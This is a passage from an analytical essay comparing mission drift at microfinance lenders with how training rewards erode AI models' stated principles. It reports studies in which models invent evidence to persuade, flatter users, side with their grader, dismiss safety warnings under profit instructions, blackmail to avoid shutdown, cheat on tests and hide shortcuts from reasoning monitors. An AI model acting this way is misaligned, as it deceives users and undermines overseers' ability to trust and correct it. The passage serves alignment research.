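When β is 0.1, misleading pitches nearly triple while sales barely change, so a company that tracked only sales would probably miss the increase. When β is 0.02, most pitches are misleading.

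The loan officer in the earlier example neglected the mission because effort was limited. An honest pitch may be just as easy for a language model to write as a misleading one, but training still makes it less common because it sells less often. If the misleading pitch sold only 45 percent of the time, the same training would make the misleading pitch less common instead.

The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, but real training usually stops earlier. It also implies that an answer with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero. This offers little protection in practice, because a model trained on a great deal of advertising is likely to give misleading pitches at least some probability.

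### Models trained to win buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this kind of pressure on two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

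For each item, the model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments on both versions. Neither method included a check on whether the winning version was true.

El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task. They had the simulated audience compare each trained model's texts with those of its untrained version, and used GPT-4o to check the texts for several kinds of harm. All figures in the table are percentages, and a win rate of 50 would mean that training made no difference.

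| Measure | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, choices | Qwen, choices and comments | Llama, untrained | Llama, choices | Llama, choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | – | 50.1 | 50.5 | – | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misleading pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: win rate | – | 52.4 | 53.0 | – | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Speeches with populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
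| Speeches with added numbers | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: win rate | – | 55.4 | 57.5 | – | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Posts with added numbers | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, where added numbers became less common under both methods even though the posts won more often.

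The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was, because it pairs some gains and harms that came from different models or training methods. It reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the version of Llama with that sales gain had a 5.7 percent rise in deceptive marketing. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism, though Qwen gained only 2.4 points from the training that produced them. The social media figures all come from one model and one method.

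The large percentage increases also start from low rates. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 57 percent, from 9 to about 15 in 1,024, and its sales hardly improved. Llama sold much better with only one to three more misleading pitches per 1,024. Qwen's social media results are stronger evidence, since its posts with added numbers rose from about 17 to 49 per 1,024 while its win rate reached 57.5 percent.

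Some of the measures are crude. GPT-4o counted any number that was not in the source text as disinformation, which would include a correct figure the tested model had learned in training and miss an invented quotation. It identified populism by phrases such as "the system is broken," which a candidate can use without saying anything false, so an increase in populism does not show that a model broke its instruction to be truthful.

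El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won at least as often on average, and misleading pitches and populism again rose in all four cases. The other measures were mixed, with no average change in added numbers in campaign speeches and slightly fewer posts encouraging unsafe acts. How much training reduces a model's honesty therefore seems to depend on what its audience likes.

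The sales gain also held up with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 percent). They did not buy or use the products, so they had no chance to penalize false claims, as El and Zou acknowledge real users might. The experiment also lacked a model trained on randomly chosen texts, which would have shown how much of the change came from the extra training itself rather than from the audience's preferences.

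### Training a prosecutor to persuade a juror

A later experiment used reinforcement learning and found much bigger changes. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Its reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers could identify invented claims more reliably than in an open debate.

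Training made the 4-billion-parameter model much better at what it was rewarded for, which was raising a juror's probability of conviction. With a stubborn juror, who started at 10 percent, the model raised the probability by 49 points before training and 86 points after. The number of invented claims per case rose from about one to more than six. By the end, the model used false information in nearly every case with a stubborn juror and in 73 percent of cases with a neutral one. The increase also appeared in two tasks outside the training, persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to follow nutrition advice.

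Wei and colleagues compared the strategies in 8,800 attempts, adjusting for the strength of each case and for differences between models and prompts. Some acceptable strategies, including logical argument, were among those most strongly associated with conviction, along with false information, misrepresentation and pressing the juror to change their belief. Because the reward did not depend on which kind of strategy was used, training reinforced whatever persuaded the juror.

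Some of the inventions were not deliberate lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether claims the models had invented were true, versions from later in training accepted more of the same false claims than earlier versions did. All versions made more mistakes when they answered as the prosecutor mid-case. Training on persuasion seems to have weakened the models' ability to recognize their own false claims, an ability they would need to follow a principle of honesty.

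Wei and colleagues also tested several safeguards:

- **Guidance.** They put definitions of acceptable and unacceptable strategies in the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of unacceptable strategies per case by 6.2 percent in the smaller model and 13.8 percent in the larger one.
- **Clean examples.** They first trained the model on 614 examples free of unacceptable strategies. Combined with guidance, examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini reduced unacceptable strategies by 45.1 and 16.4 percent before reinforcement learning.
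- **Penalties.** They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each unacceptable strategy. With guidance, this reduced the number of such strategies by 56.7 and 55.3 percent. Adding the examples from GPT-5.4-mini increased the reductions to 72.1 and 60.5 percent.
- **Lie detection.** They trained the model to recognize invented claims. It became almost perfect at this, but used about as many unacceptable strategies as before.

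The benefits of guidance and clean examples faded when training rewarded only persuasion. In some cases, the model correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its speech to the juror. The penalty worked better because it changed the reward, making a forbidden strategy worth using only if it raised the probability of conviction by more than 30 percentage points.

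The penalty also made the models less persuasive than training without it, and it reduced coercion more than distortion. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, flagged unacceptable strategies during training and judged the final results, so the prosecutor may have learned partly to avoid the tricks this judge could recognize.

### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem reached the public on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's Model Spec, which states how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged this sort of flattery.

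OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a mixture of rewards, including whether answers are correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec. The update that made the model sycophantic added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

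A new reward can do this without anyone deciding to favor flattery. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts half as much as the main reward, the frank answer has the higher total, 1.10 to 1.05. If the two count equally, the flattering answer does, 1.50 to 1.40.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the model did well on the company's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call." A lender makes a similar mistake when it relies on customer satisfaction surveys, which can look good even when a loan does not help.

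The company noticed the problem within days. It changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

This is the best evidence here from a widely used model, but it is weaker than an experiment for judging the effect of any one reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. User approval also differs from revenue. A company can want approval because satisfied users stay and pay, or because it takes approval as a sign that the model is helping them.

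### Models that side with their grader

Good behavior in training can also be misleading. A model that always keeps its promises may have learned to value honesty, or it may have learned to do whatever scores well. As long as the grader rewards honesty, the two are hard to tell apart.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run to improve its abilities, without safety training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

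| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. A developer whose grader rewarded honesty would have seen the model keep 91 percent of its promises and might have concluded that the model's principles were secure.

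Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with choices that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and European law as training continued. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the model's choices changed much less during training, so it is unlikely that o3 had simply become more responsive to the documents.

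Learning to cheat seems to make models more susceptible to a grader's supposed preferences. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The grader's supposed preferences shifted the ordinary version's behavior by an average of 33 percentage points, and shifted the behavior of a version trained to cheat on tests by 86 points.

The versions of o3 were not the finished product, and the results apply mainly to coding. The reward was also for completing tasks rather than making money. Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. The difference could come from the models, their training or the details of the test, and one attempt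 is not enough to tell which.

### Why unrewarded habits spread

In these experiments nobody set out to reward lying or flattery. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how a habit can spread anyway, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the trait depends only on the question and the answer, its average level changes by

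ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers that show more of the trait also tend to gain probability.

In the sales example with β at 0.1, training multiplies the probability of a misleading pitch by 2.67 and that of an honest pitch by 0.98. The covariance is 0.017, which matches the rise in misleading pitches from 1 to 2.7 percent. A trait can also spread without helping to earn the reward. If misleading pitches were longer than honest ones, training would also lengthen the average pitch, even if length had no effect on sales.

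Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small model doing multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included the user's suggested answer, which was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The equation closely tracked how often wrong suggestions changed the model's answer as training progressed. When suggestions are usually right, correct answers usually agree with the user, so rewarding correctness can also reinforce agreement.

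The same process can protect a principle. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, traits spread if they were associated with good answers and became rarer if they were associated with bad ones. If honest answers tend to earn more, rewarding a model for revenue should make it more honest. Similarly, village meetings that improve repayment can survive a bonus for loans.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related method called trait selection decomposition. The method measures which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait rather than its symptoms.

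*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse training makes a model more likely to start reasoning about its reward. A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose each successful training step makes the approach it used 10 percent more common relative to the alternatives, and the general approach of working out what the grader wants starts out 10,000 times rarer than approaches that suit particular tasks. If the model takes 100 steps on one task, the general approach and the specialized one can each gain from all 100, so the general one stays 10,000 times rarer. If the 100 steps are spread evenly over 50 tasks, each specialized approach gains from only two of them, while the general approach can still gain from all 100 and end up slightly more common than any specialized one.

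### Instructions to pursue profit

The closest human parallel to a profit instruction is the appeal to the mission at the two Philippine banks, which changed what trainers told loan officers but not how the banks paid them.

Eric So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, gave eight models from eight companies the role of financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read a document containing an ambiguous warning. In one of these documents, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was below the company's threshold for alerting the board. The company's written policies required the assistant to escalate safety trends that might foreshadow a serious incident.

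These policies were the same in every trial. In some trials, the instructions also said that the assistant's "primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability" (Meridian is the company) and that it should neither escalate routine variation nor miss material risks. Another version also described the costs of both mistakes. Each combination of three documents, three sets of instructions and eight models was run 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials.

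With no stated objective, the models recommended alerting the board in 74.4 percent of trials. The rate fell to 60.5 percent under the basic profit instruction and 66.0 percent when the instruction described both costs. A panel of three models judged that responses dismissed the risk more often under these instructions, by 6.8 and 5.4 percentage points respectively. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also among the eight models tested. Human reviewers agreed with the panel about as often as they agreed with one another.

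The models acknowledged the risk in over 99 percent of trials, so they had not overlooked the warnings. Their use of financial arguments changed. With no stated objective, 56.0 percent of their written reasoning cited profit as a reason to escalate, for example because an investigation would cost less than a lawsuit. Under the basic profit instruction, this share fell to 46.1 percent, while the share that used the objective to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2 to 36.1 percent.

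The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed risks 20.7 points more often under the profit instruction, and xAI's Grok 3 Mini also shifted by more than 15 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model barely changed. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini shrank from about 20 points to 3 with more reasoning effort. With only eight models tested, it is hard to predict how another would respond. The overall effect was statistically significant in four of five analyses and fell just short (p = 0.060) in one that accounted for both the differences between models and their small number.

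It is also unclear whether profit itself was responsible. In another experiment with four models, So removed the sentence about escalating too much or too little and varied only the objective.

| Stated objective | Change in risk-dismissing judgments | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize efficiency | +9.7 points | 0.003 |
| Maximize growth | +9.7 points | 0.003 |
| Maximize profit | +8.3 points | 0.011 |
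| Sound business judgment | +7.2 points | 0.027 |
| Stakeholder aligned | +6.4 points | 0.051 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 points | 0.051 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 points | 0.062 |
| Safety only | +0.6 points | 0.93 |

The paper treats objectives such as sound judgment and diligence as serving profit, and concludes that the direction of the objective causes the effect. But a careful manager could cite either objective as a reason to investigate. Because every document included an expert's reassurance, almost any businesslike objective may instead lead a model to act like an executive who trusts the in-house expert. The safety result shows that not every objective has this effect, but it doesn't isolate profit as the cause. Testing an objective unrelated to business, such as writing clearly, would help to separate the two explanations.

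The "profit plus safety" result matters most for hybrid organizations because that combination is closest to their own missions. Naming safety alongside profit did not clearly remove the effect, though this estimate is on the edge of statistical significance.

Some readers will object that the models were only following instructions. The paper argues that companies will routinely give AI systems profit objectives and would not want those objectives to make them hide warnings. This argument is persuasive for serious hazards, but the documents were deliberately ambiguous, and a company might reasonably want its board to see fewer borderline cases. Every model escalated unmistakable dangers, regardless of its profit instructions.

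## Protecting stated principles in training, and the limits of the comparison

A lender that wants its staff to keep serving the poor can pay them for mission work, pay them a flat wage, or check what they do in the field. A developer training a model has a counterpart to each of these options.

| At a lender | In training |
|---|---|
| Loan officer | Model |
| Bonus for loans and repayments | Training reward |
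| Mission statement | Written principles |
| Social audit or rating | Evaluation, a set of tests of the model's behavior |

The multitasking problem carries over most directly. Lessons about hiring carry over least, since a developer makes its model instead of choosing among applicants.

### An older comparison with contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) made a related comparison. It started from the economists' idea of a complete contract, which sets a worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

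A training reward has gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that errors like this are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable." Human contracts work because law and custom fill their gaps. A loan officer whose contract mentions only repayments still knows not to steal from borrowers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build AI that could fill gaps similarly, and written principles are one attempt at this.

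They also pointed out a weakness in the comparison. A worker arrives with goals of their own, while a designer sets an AI system's goal, so in principle the system's goal should match the designer's. But the two conflict again once the system is trained on a reward that differs from what the designer wants.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, consider this difference smaller than it looks, because parents and managers also try to instill goals. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, draws a sharper distinction, arguing that an artificial agent has no inherent values and that its goals conflict with ours because nobody can specify an objective completely. This account fits a system trained from scratch on one objective better than it fits a language model, which picks up many tendencies from human writing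 before it receives any reward.

### Motives that come from training

The loan bonus at the Pakistani nonprofit harmed village groups but barely changed what the field assistants said they cared about. A model has no comparable motives from outside its training. The reward changes the same parameters that encode whatever commitment to honesty the model has, so that commitment is more likely to weaken.

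A loan officer can also quit, and although the lender then loses a devoted employee, managers learn that something is wrong. A model cannot resign during training, so erosion of its stated principles is more likely to go unnoticed.

However, a developer can train a model directly on its stated principles, which makes them less likely to erode. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that it is over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, more than ten times the length of the standing instructions published for Claude Opus 4.5. According to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, Anthropic uses the document both in training on examples and in reinforcement learning. The Philippine banks, by contrast, appealed to their mission without changing the officers' bonuses.

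Anthropic found that some of its models would blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

In a related experiment, training a model on examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

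Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating. They say developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

### Copying, testing and retraining

Researchers needed 15 months and 35 field units to learn how two bonuses affected village groups in Pakistan. An AI developer can copy a model, train each copy on a different reward and give them all the same test thousands of times. It can also restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Erosion of a stated principle is therefore less likely to last in a model than at a lender, if the tests measure that principle. If they miss it, the damage spreads further than it would at a lender, because every copy of the model has the same fault, while a lender's officers rarely all change at once.

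Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how quickly testing and retraining can now be done. They used teams of AI agents to develop training methods for small open models (about 2 to 7 billion parameters). Each team worked on one of ten measurable failures, such as deception or flattery, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

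The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvement also appeared on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed ideas. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 attempts.

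Lenders' social audits could combine measures the way the scoring system does. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues therefore used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap to a perfect score on one test and none of it on another would have an ordinary average of 40 percent, but its geometric mean is zero. A lender scored this way could not make up for rising debt among borrowers by lending to more women.

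Chen and colleagues also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a better score by chance.

They did not test whether the repairs would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer that fixes deception in a model and later trains it for sales needs to know whether the fix will last.

### Whether trained-in principles survive later training

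Kutasov and colleagues trained their models further with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the benefits of the constitution training persisted. That reward favored the same conduct as the constitution, so it resembled a bonus for mission work. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behavior improved on dozens of benchmarks, and the gains held up under adversarial pressure.

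Early training can also determine what a model later learns from ambiguous examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if they had first trained on documents describing different principles.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used a setting close to a lender's dilemma to test how much conflict such an effect can withstand. In their invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk's charter requires it to choose the qualified crew that has had the least work, and makes no mention of cost. A clerk that maximized only profit would choose the cheapest crew.

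The researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents that described clerks following the charter. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. In a second version, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored profit over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

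Price affected the model's choices more after this change. The model became much less likely to follow the charter as the charter's crew grew more expensive. Similarly, a lender in Armendáriz and Szafarz's model abandons poor clients once the extra cost of serving them is high enough. Yet in conversation, both versions endorsed the charter about equally often.

A small share of examples could also move a model toward the mission. When Baines and colleagues started with documents about profit-seeking clerks, making 2 percent of the examples favor the charter cut profit-seeking choices from 92 to 46 percent.

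Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence on the model even without rewarding it for breaking the charter. Baines and colleagues trained another model on tasks where the charter and profit agreed. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, the earlier charter documents made only a small difference to its choices, and it picked the cheaper crew slightly more than half the time. When it did write out its reasoning, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

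These results come from an invented world, mostly with one training run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods. But Baines and colleagues also cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* as finding that the effects of such documents tend to disappear when developers later train a model to reason.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded models for breaking their principles outright. They first trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on constitutions with five rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. This training used documents, sample answers and reinforcement learning, which supported the principles more than documents alone could. They then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems.

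Halfway through, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82 percent of such requests, compared with 60 percent for the constitution-trained models. By the end, the rates were almost the same. Rewarding the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise in harmful answers, but the rate still reached 65 percent.

The damage was worst in the conduct that earned the reward. Khursheed and colleagues also trained models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The constitution-trained models learned to cheat on similar coding tasks, but on different kinds of written tasks they still cheated about half as often as the original model. After training on harmful requests, lying on a separate honesty test barely rose. The experiment was deliberately artificial, used one fairly small model, and gave each constitution only one training run.

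It also complicates the advice to explain the reasons behind a rule. The constitutions had the same rules but gave different reasons for them, or none, and these differences had little effect on what survived. Explanations may help a model apply a principle in new situations, as Kutasov and colleagues found, without protecting the principle when training rewards breaking it.

Continuing to train on earlier data may help. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) simulated much simpler learners that had first learned rules of conduct from people, then rewarded them only for completing tasks. Learners that trained only on their newest experience went from breaking the rules less than 1 percent of the time to more than 99 percent. Those that kept training on all their earlier data almost never broke them.

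Repetition also preserves bad habits. Networks that were trained on the task reward first and kept full access to earlier data still broke the rules about 10 percent of the time after ten times as much later training with people.

### Scoring the principle

The most direct remedy is to include the principle in the reward. In the sales example with β at 0.02, training raised the share of misleading pitches from 1 percent to 60 percent, because a misleading pitch received 0.1 more reward on average than an honest one. If a grader subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every misleading pitch, the advantage disappears and the share stays at 1 percent.

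If the grader catches only half of the misleading pitches, at random, the average penalty is 0.05, which leaves an advantage of 0.05. Training then multiplies the odds of a misleading pitch by exp(0.05/0.02), or about 12, and 11 percent of pitches end up misleading.

A bigger penalty can make up for misleading pitches that the grader misses at random, but not for a kind that it always misses. Suppose half of the misleading pitches contain false numbers, which the grader always catches, and the other half hide a serious defect, which it never detects. Training then favors the pitches that hide defects.

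| What the grader catches | Misleading pitches, penalty of 0.1 | Misleading pitches, penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every misleading pitch | 1% | Under 0.01% |
| A random half | 11% | 1% |
| False numbers but never hidden defects | 43% | 43% |

A developer is therefore better off with several graders that make different mistakes than with one grader and a heavy penalty. The single judge in Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment may have had such a blind spot.

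Someone also has to turn an abstract principle into a score. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on adapting AI models for national use, describes one way to do this. Its developers worked with experts to collect contested issues from more than 100 countries. Software generated a policy for each issue, describing how a model that followed the constitution should respond, and people reviewed a sample of these policies. The developers used the policies to score the model's answers, and its scores rose during training. This shows that the model learned to satisfy the policies, so it would also have learned any mistakes in the ones nobody reviewed.

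The score also has to cover the tasks where cheating is tempting. Khursheed and colleagues mixed questions about the constitution into the coding training, at about a quarter of each step. Some of the questions were about not gaming a metric, but the models cheated on the coding tasks as much as before. A lender would have a similar problem if it rewarded officers for good answers in an ethics class but paid them only for collections in the field.

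### Weakening the commercial reward

When nobody can score how well a model follows the principle, a developer can reduce the reward that conflicts with it. Giné and colleagues similarly recommend a flat wage when an employer cannot reward the mission. In the sales example, halving the reward for each sale cuts the share of misleading pitches from 60 to 11 percent, as does catching half of them.

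But a weaker reward also teaches less of what the developer wants. Suppose the model has another option, an honest pitch that it has researched carefully. Like the misleading pitch, this one starts at 1 percent and sells 60 percent of the time.

| Training with β at 0.02 | Misleading | Honest, researched | Honest, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Full reward for sales | 38% | 38% | 25% |
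| Half the reward for sales | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Full reward, with 0.1 off every misleading pitch | 0.4% | 60% | 40% |

Halving the reward for sales weakens the incentive to research a pitch as much as the incentive to mislead. A reliable penalty for misleading pitches lets the model improve at selling honestly, so weakening the reward makes sense mainly where such a penalty isn't available. For example, a developer could stop rewarding users' approval of medical advice, where patients may prefer comforting answers to true ones, but keep rewarding approval of jokes.

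Flat pay also affects people and models differently. A loan officer on a flat wage still has personal reasons to help villagers, while a model with a weak reward stays close to whatever its earlier training produced. If that training did not make the model honest, removing the sales reward will not make it honest. A modest cut to the reward may not be enough either, since 2 percent of examples overrode the charter in the trading experiment.

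### Judging conduct instead of stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer may be tempted to penalize any reasoning that mentions a shortcut, a way to score well without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google did this by accident in one training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning.

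The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

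In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. It may not have caused the extra shortcuts, since rewarding shortcuts tends to encourage them anyway. A bank that docked the pay of officers who admitted avoiding poor applicants would probably hear fewer admissions too, and would learn little about which applicants the officers were turning away.

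Reasoning that cites a principle is no better proof of good conduct. After Khursheed and colleagues' constitution-trained models were trained on harmful requests, they prefaced 92 percent of their harmful answers with reasons why their rules did not apply. In one case, a model described a shiv as "just a small weapon." The original model did this for only 34 percent of its harmful answers. The constitution-trained models had learned to discuss their rules and then learned to find exceptions to them under the later reward.

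Developers can still learn from the reasoning if they read it without scoring it. On one set of coding tasks, the weakest of three AI monitors missed more of the constitution-trained models' cheating without access to their reasoning. On a harder set, all three monitors caught less of these models' cheating than of the original model's. The constitution-trained models seem to have cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot, so finding few violations is weaker evidence of good behavior than it appears.

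To judge the sales assistant's conduct, the developer would compare each pitch with the product's actual specifications and base the penalty on that comparison. It could use the model's reasoning to decide which pitches to investigate first. But if it then discarded every version of the model whose reasoning mentioned misleading customers, it would be selecting for models that don't mention it, much as the penalty in Google's training run did.

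## Ownership and outside oversight of AI companies

A developer can include its stated principles in the training reward or leave them out, and its owners and directors decide who makes that choice. Anthropic and OpenAI are both hybrids, companies that have a social mission but depend on sales and investors' money. Anthropic's stated mission is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity.

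Anthropic is not short of cash, but it has to keep growing to pay for the computing power and infrastructure it has committed to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand.

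Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It announced that buyers had taken 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of these, according to the pricing notice (Anthropic, 2026), so about 98 percent of the money went to the company, before fees. In the Compartamos sale, all the money went to the existing owners. Anthropic can therefore argue that its sale pays for its mission, though the new shareholders will also expect a return.

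### From revenue to training rewards

Neither company has said that it trains models directly on sales or subscriptions. The best-documented link from revenue to reward is users' opinions. Both companies sell subscriptions and charge businesses for the text their software exchanges with a model. Users show what they think of the product by, for example, rating an answer, asking for another one or canceling. OpenAI has confirmed that ratings entered the reward for the GPT-4o update that flattered users, but it did not say how much weight they had.

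| Link between revenue and reward | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings form part of a training reward | Documented for OpenAI's April 2025 update |
| Trial users' reactions affect whether a model is released | Documented for the same update |
| Written principles form part of the reward | Documented at both companies |
| Answers that users rate highly also keep them subscribed | Inferred |
| Developers train most on tasks that customers pay for | Inferred |
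| Managers choose rewards in order to raise revenue | Inferred |

A company can also favor commercial success without changing any reward. Suppose it trains ten versions of a model that differ slightly in how much they flatter users, then releases the one that keeps the most users in a trial. If flattery makes users more likely to stay, the released version will probably flatter more than the average of the ten. OpenAI's release of the GPT-4o update worked in a similar way.

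If managers do choose rewards or releases with revenue in mind, the main internal check on them is whoever can replace them.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares, describes five classes of stock.

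| Class and holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
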